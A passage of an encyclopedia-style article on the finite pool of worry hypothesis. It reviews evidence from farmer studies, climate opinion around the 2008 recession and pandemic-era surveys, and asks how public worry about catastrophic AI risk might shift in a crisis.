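# The finite pool of worry hypothesis and catastrophic AI risk

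## What the hypothesis says and how it came to be applied to AI

The finite pool of worry hypothesis, from the psychology of risk, is that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Suppose a woman who worries about climate change hears that her employer is about to close. If the hypothesis is right, she will then worry less about climate change, even though she has learned nothing new about it.

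Psychologists developed the idea in work on farmers and the weather, and climate researchers took it up to explain why public concern about warming rises and falls. Since 2023, people have used the same reasoning in disputes about artificial intelligence, often without naming it. It underlies the expectation that a war or a recession will make people stop thinking about AI catastrophe, and the complaint that talk of catastrophe makes them less concerned about the harm AI already does.

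### From farmers to global warming

The idea goes back to a 1991 paper by the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who asked people whether they would rather have two emotional events close together or apart in time. People generally preferred to spread them out. Linville and Fischer explained that coping with a bad event uses limited emotional resources, which recover with time, so two bad events on one day are harder to cope with than the same two a month apart. Their choice problems concerned the timing of events, which is a separate question from whether fear of a drought reduces fear of a tax rise. Later authors moved to that second question rather quickly.

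Elke Weber, now a psychologist at Princeton University, applied the idea to environmental concern. Weber (1998), in *Perception and expectation of climate change*, a book chapter that most later papers date to 1997, surveyed 48 Illinois farmers to study how farmers perceive a changing climate and what they do about it. About half of them did not believe in global warming. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, trace the hypothesis to this chapter and say it was originally meant to explain why environmental concern fluctuates.

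*The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) reports the first direct test in a climate setting, with fourteen members of a farmers' association in the Argentine Pampas. Each farmer received maps of two imaginary farms with six plots apiece, a planting history and a set of expected prices, and decided what to grow in the coming season. The farmers then received a seasonal forecast of La Niña conditions, which mean a very dry spring in that region, and decided again. Both times, they rated four worries from 0 ("not at all worried") to 10 ("extremely worried"). The forecast was the only thing the researchers changed between the two rounds.

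| Mean worry of 14 farmers | Before the forecast | After the forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 | +0.9 |
| Politics and its effect on taxes | 8.6 | 8.1 | −0.5 |
| Prices of inputs such as seed | 4.7 | 6.5 | +1.8 |
| Prices of crops at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 | +0.2 |
| Sum of the four | 28.9 | 31.3 | +2.4 |

The political situation had not changed, but the farmers worried about it slightly less after seeing the drought forecast. Hansen and colleagues called this "some evidence" of a finite pool, and the result hardly supports a stronger claim. The fall was significant only at the 10% level, looser than the usual 5%. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing a forecast, so the half-point fall could also have come from answering the same question a second time.

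The rest of the table fits the hypothesis badly. Three of the four worries increased. Worry about input prices rose the most, twice as much as worry about climate, although the farmers had received no new information about prices. Perhaps a drought gives farmers good reason to worry about money they have spent on seed and fertilizer. Still, the input-price result alone would suggest that worry about one risk increases worry about others.

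Hansen and colleagues also reported that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with a correlation of −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. Neither correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with fourteen people requires a magnitude of about 0.53. Differences between farmers are also weak evidence about how one worry affects another within the same person, since some people follow politics and others follow the weather.

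The study reached a wide readership through *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006), which asked why global warming did not frighten the public. Weber argued that worry moves people to protect themselves, but that they worry mostly about what they have experienced firsthand, and they learn about warming through statistics about the future. Weber warned that making the consequences vivid to raise concern could backfire, because more concern about warming might mean less concern about other risks, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Weber therefore advised scientists and policy makers to consider the whole portfolio of risks they want the public to keep in view. As a real-world example, Weber suggested that fear of terrorism after September 11, 2001 had reduced Americans' concern about the environment and civil liberties, but gave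 no survey figures.

When retelling the farmer study, Weber reported the rise in worry about climate, the fall in worry about politics and the two correlations, but omitted the sample size and the jump in worry about input prices. Later summaries have been less precise. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a study of wartime Ukraine, describes the Argentine result as one about "climate change concerns", although the farmers had rated their worry about the weather in a single growing season.

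Sources disagree about who coined the term. The Association for Psychological Science credits Linville and Fischer in a magazine cover story, while *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, an article on climate.org, credits Weber's 2006 paper. The term is older than that paper, since it appears in quotation marks in the 2004 farmer report. The 2008 financial crisis made it popular, as researchers used it to explain why concern about the climate had fallen.

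### Worry, attention, priority and the media agenda

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating four different quantities as one. The example of the woman whose employer is closing can show how they differ.

- **Worry** is how concerned she says she is about a threat when someone asks her about it directly, for instance on a scale from 0 to 10.
- **Attention** is how much she thinks, reads or talks about the threat. Researchers ask people to report it, or count posts on social media.
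- **Priority** is the place she gives an issue when she has to choose among issues, as when a pollster asks for the most important problem facing the country.
- **The media agenda** is the distribution of news coverage among issues at a given time. It is a fact about newspapers and broadcasters, and she may never see most of it.

After the bad news, she may skip articles about the climate because she is writing job applications, and she may choose unemployment when a pollster lets her name only one issue. She is then paying less attention to climate change and giving it lower priority. But if asked how much climate change worries her, she may still answer 8 out of 10, as she did last month.

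Three of these quantities have an obvious limit. A day has a fixed number of hours, a front page has room for only a few stories, and a list of three issues has only three places. When one item takes up more of the time or space, the others get less, and explaining this requires no theory of emotion. Worry has no obvious limit, and a person who scores each threat separately on a questionnaire can give them all a 10. The finite pool of worry is therefore a substantive claim, and a drop in the number of news stories or tweets about the climate cannot establish it.

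People can also give a risk lower priority for reasons that have little to do with a shortage of worry. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out several competing predictions about how one crisis changes people's view of another. In one, which it calls rational prioritization, people compare the dangers they face and deliberately put the chronic ones lower for a while. People who do this can still worry about the chronic dangers.

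Authors often blur these distinctions without saying so. Błaszczyk and Dyczek define the hypothesis as a claim about a limited capacity for concern, then cite a fall in social-media discussion of climate change as evidence for it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress and sleep among young people, cites decreases in worry, in online discussion and in attention to climate coverage as evidence for a single claim. The review does usefully warn that worry and anxiety are different concepts, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

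Survey questions also sometimes measure beliefs about a problem rather than worry about it. Evensen and colleagues tested the finite pool of worry hypothesis by asking people whether climate change was real and how serious they thought it was. But a person can judge a problem very serious without worrying about it. The researchers themselves suggested that future studies use measures closer to feeling.

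### The limit on total worry

A little notation makes the hypothesis easier to test. Let $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ be the strength of a person's worry about each of $n$ threats, and let $W$ be the most worry that person can sustain in total. The hypothesis is then

$$w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n \le W.$$

The difference between $W$ and the current sum is spare capacity. One worry can rise by up to that amount without any other having to change. If it rises by more, the other worries must together fall by at least the excess.

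Suppose Anna and Ben each have a limit of 20. Anna's worries are money at 4, climate change at 6 and AI at 3, for a total of 13. Ben's are money at 7, climate change at 8 and AI at 5, for a total of 20. Both then hear that their jobs are in danger, and each one's worry about money rises by 5 points. Anna's total becomes 18, still under the limit, so her worries about climate change and AI can stay the same. Ben's total would become 25, so his other worries have to fall by 5 points. The inequality would be satisfied if he stopped worrying about AI altogether, if his worry about climate change dropped from 8 to 3, or if both fell by smaller amounts that add up to 5.

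Anna's case is not evidence of displacement, meaning a fall in one worry caused by a rise in another, or evidence against the hypothesis, which doesn't require her other worries to fall. In a sample of nine people like Anna and one like Ben, combined worry about climate change and AI would fall by an average of half a point, which a small survey could easily miss.

This makes the hypothesis hard to refute. The farmer study did not measure $W$, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it directly. Whenever a survey finds that a new crisis has left old worries unchanged, a defender can reply that the respondents had spare capacity. That reply is legitimate, but if most people have spare capacity most of the time, even during a major crisis, then the limit exists but explains almost nothing about public opinion.

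The farmer data also do not show that a limit on worry made worry about politics fall. The sum of the four average ratings rose from 28.9 to 31.3. If the farmers' other worries, about health or family, did not change, the average farmer had at least 2.4 points of spare capacity before the forecast, and the limit did not force worry about politics to fall. Some individual farmers may still have been at their limit, which averages cannot show. Adding up ratings also assumes that a point of worry about taxes equals a point of worry about rain, which no one has shown.

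Most researchers probably mean that a rise in one worry tends to lower the others somewhat, even in people who are nowhere near their limit. This version is easier to test than the idea of a hard ceiling because it predicts that average worry about older threats will fall when a large new threat appears. A large survey that finds no fall would be evidence against it.

Neither version determines what happens after a crisis. When Ben's job is safe again, his worry about money falls, and the inequality allows his worry about AI to return but doesn't require it to. If a worry doesn't recover, that doesn't refute the hypothesis, though it gives some reason to suspect that something other than the crisis reduced it.

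### Two applications to AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a disaster on a similar scale, including through loss of human control. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes the statement, which is the best-known expression of concern about this risk.

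The hypothesis bears on this risk in two ways, in opposite directions. First, if a recession, a war or a pandemic makes people more afraid for their income or their lives, they should worry less about AI catastrophe. By Weber's account of global warming, this worry should be easy to displace, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe and most people know of the danger only from experts who disagree about it.

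The same paper also gives a reason why results about climate change may not carry over to AI unchanged, although they are the best evidence available on how worry about a distant risk changes in a crisis. Weber reviewed research in which two qualities make a hazard frightening: dread, which comes from catastrophic consequences and a lack of control, and unfamiliarity. Nuclear accidents rank high on dread, and DNA technology ranks high on unfamiliarity. Weber thought gradual warming ranked low on both, since people think they know what warmer weather is like and can imagine moving away from it. Loss of control over a new kind of machine would presumably rank high on both.

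Critics of the extinction debate apply the reasoning in reverse, arguing that worry about AI catastrophe crowds out worry about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price also cites a *Washington Post* article from the following week, in which critics accused those who fear an AI apocalypse of fixating on one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, named the critics' claim the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it with news headlines.

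Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and warns that such an emotive issue may backfire, but concedes that it at least draws the public and policymakers to AI safety. On that view, talk of catastrophe could bring new attention to AI as a whole rather than crowd out other concerns.

The distraction claim is also sometimes about individuals and sometimes about institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which breaks the argument into premises, includes among the alleged effects that political leaders aim their legislative proposals at future AI. That concerns what governments work on. A parliament could neglect biased hiring software even if voters stayed as worried about it as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between what individuals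 are concerned about and what institutions fund, study and regulate.

Evidence for one application therefore gives little support to the other. A finding that war makes people less afraid of AI catastrophe would not show that fear of AI catastrophe makes them less concerned about biased software. People mostly think of war and AI as separate subjects, but extinction and biased software are both concerns about AI, and someone who comes to distrust AI for one reason may well distrust it for the other.

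There are three rival views of how the outbreak of a war would affect a person's fear of AI catastrophe. If worry itself is limited, and the person is at or near the limit, fear of the war will reduce their fear of AI. If only attention is limited, the person will think and read less about AI but report as much worry about it as before when asked. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) call this possibility the finite pool of attention in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. If worry spreads from one threat to another, which psychologists call affect generalization, the war will make the person more afraid of AI as well.

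## The view that worry is limited, and the case of the 2008 financial crisis

The standard example for the claim that worry is limited is the fall in concern about climate change around the 2008 financial crisis. Evensen and colleagues found little sign that the COVID-19 pandemic had reduced climate concern in Britain, but even they wrote that the 2008 recession had displaced it. The theory that worry is limited is more persuasive than most of the data people have used to support it.

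### Why a nearby threat should push out a distant one

The theory starts from Weber's idea that worry acts as an early warning, moving people to protect themselves. People can also judge risks by statistics and explicit rules, but this takes training and effort, and when the result conflicts with what they feel, they usually follow the feeling. Someone with a phobia of spiders may know that avoiding them is pointless and still avoid them. A defender of the hypothesis can add that alarm about a new danger should reduce alarm about older ones, because someone equally alarmed about every danger would not know which to deal with first.

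Weber also argued that worry can end well before the danger does. The Illinois farmers who worried about global warming tended to irrigate, insure their crop prices or lobby the government, but rarely did more than one of these. Weber called this the single action bias and compared worry to a flag that comes down once a person has done something about the danger. This fits the idea that people limit how much they worry, although here worry ends without a second threat.

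The hypothesis also draws on the limits of attention. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, pointed out that people cannot save or borrow attention as they can money, and that money and family troubles compete with climate news for it. If people worry only about what is on their minds, limited attention also limits worry. A weakness of this argument is that an interviewer's question about climate change brings it back to mind, and the worry may return with it.

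Nearby threats should take up more of people's limited worry because people can picture them in detail. A worker who expects to lose her job next month can imagine telling her family and missing the rent. Coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years is more abstract, so it frightens people less.

Personal experience adds to the advantage. In an experiment by Weber and two colleagues, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9, while in the other nine cards out of ten paid $10 and the rest paid nothing, so both decks paid the same on average. Of the people who learned the payoffs by turning over cards, 24% chose the safe deck, compared with 72% of those who saw the odds in a pie chart. People who learn from experience give the most weight to recent events, and a rare bad outcome usually hasn't happened recently. In 2008 few Americans had suffered noticeably from global warming,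 but many knew someone who had lost a job.

Some evidence supports this ordering of threats. Marasco, Romano and Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, analyzed surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 and found that a rise in economic worries often reduced environmental worries. They proposed a "pyramid of worries" with the economy at the bottom and the environment at the top, where it is easiest to displace. But the survey question let respondents give only two answers, so it measured priority more than worry. They also found that a rise in environmental worry often increased economic worry. If the two shared a limit, economic worry should have fallen instead, so this result fits the hypothesis poorly.

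### The surveys behind the 2008 example

Weber has applied the theory to 2008 several times. In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she explained the 2008 dip in climate concern the same way as the one after September 11: "We only have so much attention and worry to go around". She added that a lot depends on what people compare climate change with, which fits a change in priorities at least as well as a change in worry.

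Weber's 2010 paper relies on Pew Research Center polls that asked Americans how serious a problem global warming was. By her figures, 47% called it very serious in 2006 and again in April 2008, but only 35% did in October 2009. Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, put the April 2008 figure at 44%, so the fall was either 12 points or 9. They also noted that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% to 57% over the same eighteen months. Weber concluded that concern about the economic meltdown and unemployment had replaced concern about the environment. The Pew figures fit that conclusion, but they don't measure how worried the same people were about their jobs.

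For Britain, the usual citation is Whitmarsh (2011), *Scepticism and uncertainty about climate change*, which compares postal surveys from 2003 and 2008. Lorraine Whitmarsh, then at Cardiff University, asked people whether they agreed that "claims that human activities are changing the climate are exaggerated". Dacey (2009) reported in *Too hot to handle* that the share who agreed rose from 15% to 29%. According to BBC News' *UK climate scepticism more common*, 551 people completed the later survey, between September and November 2008. With that many respondents, the margin of error on the 29% is about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise.

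The connection between the rise and worry is less clear. People can think campaigners exaggerate and still be worried, and public uncertainty about climate change barely changed between the two surveys. When Dacey reported the results in September 2009, Whitmarsh suggested the way British schools teach science as an explanation. In the 2011 paper, she interpreted the results using the finite pool of worry, along with motivated reasoning, in which people reach the conclusions that suit them, and confirmation bias, in which they favor evidence for what they already believe.

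Kahn and Kotchen, both economists, assembled the most detailed American evidence, from three sources.

The Google search data are the most convincing of these. Kahn and Kotchen compared weekly searches for "global warming" in each state, from January 2004 to February 2010, with the state's unemployment rate. They controlled for anything that affected all states in the same month, such as a heat wave or Al Gore's Nobel Prize. When unemployment in a state rose by one percentage point, searches for "global warming" fell by 0.052 standard deviations and searches for "unemployment" rose by 0.060. In a state where unemployment rose four points more than elsewhere, searches about warming would therefore fall by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This is a modest effect on attention, and searches are weak evidence of how worried people were.

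The effect was also stronger in Democratic states. Kahn and Kotchen suggested that Republicans' concern was lower to begin with and varied less. But their estimates imply that rising unemployment went with slightly *more* searches for "global warming" in states where John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president in 2004, had won less than about 41% of the vote. This may be a side effect of fitting a straight line to the data, but if the increase is real, a general limit on worry doesn't explain it.

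Their second source was a pair of national surveys by the Yale Project on Climate Change, with 2,189 people in October 2008 and a new sample of 1,001 around New Year 2010. Average unemployment in the respondents' states rose from 6.3% to 9.9% between the surveys. Each additional percentage point of unemployment was associated with a 3.4-point fall in the probability that a person thought global warming was happening, or about 12 points over the whole period. Higher unemployment was also associated with less support for regulating carbon dioxide and for action by Congress, but none of the five questions was about worry.

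The third source was a question about priorities that the Public Policy Institute of California asked residents eleven times between January 2008 and May 2009: "Which ONE issue facing California today do you think is the MOST important?" From almost 23,000 answers, Kahn and Kotchen estimated that a 3.15-point rise in a county's unemployment rate would cut the share choosing the environment from 1.4% to 0.7%. They correctly described this as a fall of more than 50%, but it amounts to only seven people in a thousand. Jobs gained far more, rising from 9.8% to 13.2%, and education and immigration each lost more than two points.

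Both survey results also became statistically insignificant when Kahn and Kotchen controlled for the date of each survey. This control removes the effect of anything that changed across the whole country, or all of California, between surveys. Without it, the estimated effect of unemployment includes the effects of every other national event in those months. For the national surveys, Kahn and Kotchen thought the result was probably insignificant because unemployment had risen by similar amounts in most states, which left little to compare. That is plausible, but it means the surveys can't separate the effect of the recession from the effects of anything else that happened at the same time.

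In 2012 Lyle Scruggs, a political scientist at the University of Connecticut, and Salil Benegal published a study of unemployment and climate opinion in the United States and Europe. Marasco and colleagues summarize its finding as a strong chilling effect of short-term economic concerns, especially unemployment. According to UConn Today's *Climate Change Skepticism Stems from Recession, UConn Study Finds*, Scruggs was not surprised that a bad economy changes people's priorities, but was puzzled that people had also come to doubt the science. The finite pool of worry hypothesis does not readily explain this doubt either, because a person who worries less about the climate when she is worried about money has no obvious reason to reject climate science.

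### From a bad economy to a displaced worry

To get from these surveys to the finite pool of worry, one has to accept four claims:

1. The economy got worse, and people worried about it more.
2. Concern about climate change fell.
3. The bad economy caused that fall.
4. It did so inside individuals, so that the people who became more worried about money became less worried about the climate.

The claim about the economy is well supported. The American recession began at the end of 2007, unemployment more than doubled within a few years, and both the Google searches and the California answers show that people turned their attention to the economy.

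Climate concern fell if "concern" covers belief in warming, judgments of its seriousness and support for policy, which are what the researchers measured. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that doubt is a way of getting rid of a worry, and Whitmarsh wrote that displaced concern shows up as doubt about whether the problem is real or severe. That may be right, but this explanation relies on motivated reasoning, which could work without any limit on worry. A man who fears for his job at a coal plant has a motive to doubt climate science however much spare capacity for worry he has. *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, a review that attributes much of the rise and fall in climate concern to the business cycle, explains the link by motivated reasoning.

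Several other explanations compete with the causal claim, and the dates of some surveys rule some of them out. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, went bankrupt on September 15, 2008, at the height of the crisis. In November 2009, someone leaked emails between climate scientists, and newspapers reported accusations that the scientists had manipulated data. Chemistry World's *Recent polls suggest the public in the UK and US are becoming increasingly skeptical* reports that 25% of 1,001 British adults polled in February 2010 did not believe the climate was changing, up from 15% in November.

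| Change in opinion | Measured between | Could the crash be the cause? | Could the emails be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Britons call the claims exaggerated (Whitmarsh) | 2003 and September–November 2008 | Only if opinion changed within weeks | No |
| Fewer Americans call warming very serious (Pew) | April 2008 and October 2009 | Yes | No |
| Less belief and policy support in the US (Yale surveys) | October 2008 and New Year 2010 | Yes, through the job losses that followed | Yes |
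| More Britons deny that the climate is changing (BBC poll) | November 2009 and February 2010 | Unlikely, more than a year later | Yes |

Whitmarsh's result is therefore the weakest evidence that the crash was responsible, although authors often cite it first. It includes no measurement between 2003 and autumn 2008, so the rise could have come at any time in those five years. A defender could point out that British money worries began before Lehman's collapse, since savers were queuing outside the failing bank Northern Rock in September 2007. This adds a year in which the economy could have been responsible, but the rise could still have come in the four years before that.

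The Pew figures fit the crash much better, and the emails cannot explain them. But other things also changed in America between April 2008 and October 2009. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush as president, and in June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions after a partisan fight. Climate concern had also been unusually high before it fell. *Partisan Polarization Widens in the U.S* describes the attention that Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* had attracted in 2006, and the boost it received from the UN climate panel's 2007 report, which called warming "unequivocal". Some decline was likely once the film was no longer new. Kahn and Kotchen's own count of stories in five national newspapers shows coverage of global warming falling from the beginning of 2007, almost a year before the recession started.

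Cold weather is another possible explanation, mainly in Britain. Carbon Brief's *New polling examines climate scepticism in detail* describes a survey in which 78% of people agreed that the climate was changing, down from 91% in 2005. The researchers suggested the cause might be unusually harsh winters, the leaked emails, or the controversy over an error about glaciers. They could not tell which, because their survey, too, compared different people years apart.

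Concern about warming clearly depends partly on politics. *Weather, Climate, and the Economy*, which combines American surveys from 2001 to 2010 with data on temperature, rainfall and unemployment, finds that liberals and Democrats were more likely to see warming as an immediate and serious problem. But a stable gap between parties cannot explain a fall in concern. For politics to explain the fall, the parties' messages, or people's response to them, must have changed.

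Defenders of the economic explanation can reply that the pattern is older than 2008, which is the best argument that the economy contributed to the fall. According to the review of economic conditions and climate opinion, environmental concern has fallen in recessions and recovered afterward since the 1970s. Leaked emails and a snowy winter can explain only one dip in a pattern that has lasted four decades.

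The recession could also have caused the fall through politics. In California, opponents of the state's climate law proposed a ballot measure, Proposition 23, to suspend it until unemployment fell below 5.5%. A recession makes arguments for delaying climate policy more attractive to politicians, and voters who hear them may lower their opinion of climate policy and then of climate science. In that case, the fall would not have come from a limit on worry.

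### Whether it happened inside individuals

Even if the recession caused the fall, it wouldn't follow that people who became more worried about money became less worried about the climate. Inferring this from averages for a country or a county is an example of the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the people in them.

According to the finite pool of worry hypothesis, when people worry more about one problem, they worry less about others. For example, in a village of ten people, three might worry about money and six about climate change in the spring. If the local factory then closes, six might worry about money and four about climate change by winter.

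| Number who worry, spring → winter | About money | About climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Three factory workers | 0 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Two pensioners | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| Five others | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Whole village | 3 → 6 | 6 → 4 |

The totals look just like displacement, but nobody swapped one worry for the other. The factory workers are as worried about the climate as they were in the spring. The only people who stopped worrying about it are two pensioners with secure incomes, who heard their party's leader call global warming a hoax. A pollster who questioned five villagers in the spring and the other five in the winter could not have discovered this. The Pew, Yale, California and British surveys have the same limitation, because they all questioned different people each time.

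To avoid this problem, Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed the same 1,043 Americans in October 2008 and again in 2011, for a study published in 2017. They asked people how the recession had affected them, and added official employment figures for their counties and house prices for their neighborhoods. They could then compare people whose own finances or local economy had suffered with people who had escaped, to see whether the first group became less likely to believe in climate change or gave climate policy a lower priority.

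They found little evidence of either. Falling belief was associated with changes in political cues, the signals people get from politicians. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz measured these partly by how each respondent's member of Congress voted on environmental bills and whether that member had joined the Tea Party Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans.

This is the best evidence on 2008, and it counts against the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule it out. The first interviews took place weeks after Lehman's bankruptcy, so the baseline would already reflect any drop in climate concern that September. A panel of this size can also miss a small effect. The study again measured belief and priority, so a person who worried less about climate change but still believed in it and gave it the same priority would count as unchanged.

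I think the strongest reply is that a recession can frighten even people who lose nothing in it. If the whole country was afraid, people who suffered losses and people who didn't may have lost their concern about the climate together, and comparing them would show no difference. This would also explain why Kahn and Kotchen's survey results weakened when they removed nationwide changes.

This reply gives up part of the theory. Economic worry was expected to displace climate worry because it is close and personal, so people who lost their own jobs should have changed the most. Yet the review that defends the link between recessions and climate concern also reports that personal employment and income have only limited effects. If a bad national economy matters and losing a job hardly does, people are probably responding to what they hear about the country from the news or from politicians. A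 proper test would measure worry about money and worry about the climate in the same people at both dates. Panel surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic came closer to doing that.

### What a recession would do to worry about AI

If the 2008 example is sound, a recession should reduce worry about AI catastrophe most among people whose worry about money has risen most. Kahn and Kotchen's Yale estimate gives a rough upper limit for the overall fall. If opinion about AI responded as strongly as belief in global warming did, a recession that raised unemployment by four percentage points would reduce the share of people concerned about AI catastrophe by about 14 percentage points.

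Mildenberger and Leiserowitz's results suggest instead that people who lose their jobs would be about as worried about AI catastrophe as similar people who keep theirs, and that any large change in worry would follow what party leaders say. A recession might well change what leaders say, for instance if politicians began to argue that the country could no longer afford to regulate AI companies. Searches about AI extinction and the number of people who name AI as the most important problem would probably fall under either account, so neither measure would help to decide between the two.

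The comparison with 2008 would fail if people blamed a recession on AI. Hardly anyone in 2008 thought they had lost their job because of climate change, but someone replaced by software has an immediate reason to fear the same technology that is supposed to be the distant threat. A downturn that began in the banks or the oil market would be a much better test, provided that researchers had started surveying people before it began.

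## The view that only attention is limited

If only attention is limited, people think and read less about older dangers during a war or a pandemic but are just as worried when asked about them. Two of the findings about the 2008 crisis would fit this view. Google searches for global warming fell where unemployment rose, yet Americans whose own finances suffered did not turn away from climate change much more than others did. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers measured both attention and worry and found roughly the pattern this view predicts.

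### Why attention has to be shared

Attention is limited because it takes time, but worry, as surveys measure it, takes no time. A father can be very worried about road accidents for years while thinking about them for a few minutes a week.

In everyday speech, worrying can also mean lying awake at night, which takes time. A man who lies awake over his job has fewer hours left to lie awake over the climate. But this is a limit on attention. He may still rate both worries at 9 out of 10, and the dispute between the two hypotheses is about those ratings.

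Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, showed that the main news outlets had little room. An American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes excluding commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* regularly carried seven or eight. Cable channels and specialist magazines were adding space, but Zhu doubted that this would let audiences follow more issues. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. The internet has since made space for news almost unlimited, so the audience's time is now the tighter limit.

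### Competition for a place on the agenda

Sociologists had a theory of this competition before psychologists applied the finite pool of worry to climate change. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, treated public attention as a scarce resource. Problems compete for it in "public arenas" such as the news media, and each arena has a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems it can deal with at once. Success in one arena helps a problem in the others, but a problem also needs a steady supply of drama to keep its place. Hilgartner and Bosk proposed a model and suggested ways to test it, but did not measure anything.

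Their theory also covers concern. According to Zhu, they thought people deal first with problems that affect them directly, and may then have little "surplus compassion" left for other people's problems. Zhu gave the example of people caring less about international problems when their own economy is doing badly. This idea is close to the finite pool of worry, although Zhu's own data were about which problems people name as important.

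Zhu turned the idea of competition into an equation for the share of the public that calls an issue the country's most important problem:

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i M_{t-1}\,Q_{i,t-1} \;-\; c\sum_i N_{i,t-1}\,P_{t-1}$$

Here $P$ is the share of people naming the main issue, say the federal budget deficit, and $M$ is the number of news stories about it. $Q_i$ is the share naming a competing issue $i$, such as a war, and $N_i$ is the number of stories about that issue. The first sum represents people who switch to the deficit from other issues because of deficit stories. Zhu multiplied stories by people because only those who currently name another issue can switch to the deficit. The second sum represents people who switch from the deficit to other issues because of stories about those issues.

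Zhu tested the equation on data from 48 weeks between June 1990 and April 1991, when the three leading issues in American polls were the deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession. For news coverage, Zhu used counts of stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three evening newscasts. For public opinion, Zhu had sixteen polls and filled in the weeks between them by drawing straight lines between their results.

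News about the deficit and the war shifted people from naming one issue to naming the other, with coefficients of about 0.5 in each direction. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and deficit news drew people away from the war when the federal government shut down that October. But more news about the war or the deficit went with more people naming the recession, perhaps because reporters often discussed what a war or a deficit would do to the economy.

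Zhu concluded that competition was the rule because four of the six relationships had the predicted sign. But two of those four were not statistically significant, so the good evidence is limited to one pair of issues. Zhu also warned that the data described the public as a whole and might not reflect what happened within individuals.

A survey from the same months suggests that attention is less limited than these results imply. Pew Research Center's *Gulf Still Top Story* (1990) reports that interest in news about the economy and the election campaigns rose markedly over the previous month. Yet 62% of Americans were still following the military situation in the Gulf very closely, about the same as in each of the three months before. People apparently made time for economic news without giving up news from the Gulf, perhaps by reading less about something else or by reading more overall.

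*Situation or Social Problem*, an analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, raises a related objection. Not all news coverage presents a social problem, so social problems need not compete only with each other. Coverage of a new problem could replace sports or celebrity news.

Television archives cover a much longer period than Zhu's study did. In a 2012 study of thirty years of Swedish television news, the Swedish media researcher Monika Djerf-Pierre found that stories about the economy and about war crowded out environmental stories in times of crisis. But another study published that year, which covered every environmental story on the main public-service news program from 1961 to 2010, found that when one environmental problem got more coverage, the others tended to get more too.

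Both Swedish results concern the media agenda, and they fit what Zhu found about the recession. Subjects compete for space when journalists see them as separate, but coverage of subjects they see as connected can rise together. If AI coverage works the same way, news of a war would push out stories about AI catastrophe, but a burst of stories about AI catastrophe might also increase coverage of biased software.

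### Attention and worry measured together

None of these studies measured worry. Sisco and colleagues measured both worry and attention, using the pandemic as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances much as an experimenter might. Elke Weber, who had introduced the finite pool of worry into climate research, was one of the seven authors. They acknowledge that no conclusive evidence for the hypothesis existed.

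The data came from Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, New York and Dallas. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, an early poster about the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, lists about 15,000 survey responses collected between December 2019 and August 2020, as well as 17.6 million tweets, 82,000 news articles and a separate survey of about 5,000 Americans in April 2020. The starting date matters because the first respondents answered before the virus had become a worldwide concern.

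The city surveys asked people how worried they were about several threats, and how much they had thought about and discussed each one. The researchers then estimated how each answer varied with the number of COVID-19 cases:

$$Y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{cases}_i) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

$Y_i$ is one person's answer, and $\beta_1$ is the change in that answer when the logarithm of daily cases rises by one. The controls are income, age, sex, education, political ideology, city and date. The supplement to the preprint, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, gives these estimates of $\beta_1$:

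| Threat | Worry | Thinking about it | Discussing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Terrorism | +0.001 (not significant) | −0.02 | −0.01 (significant only at the 10% level) |

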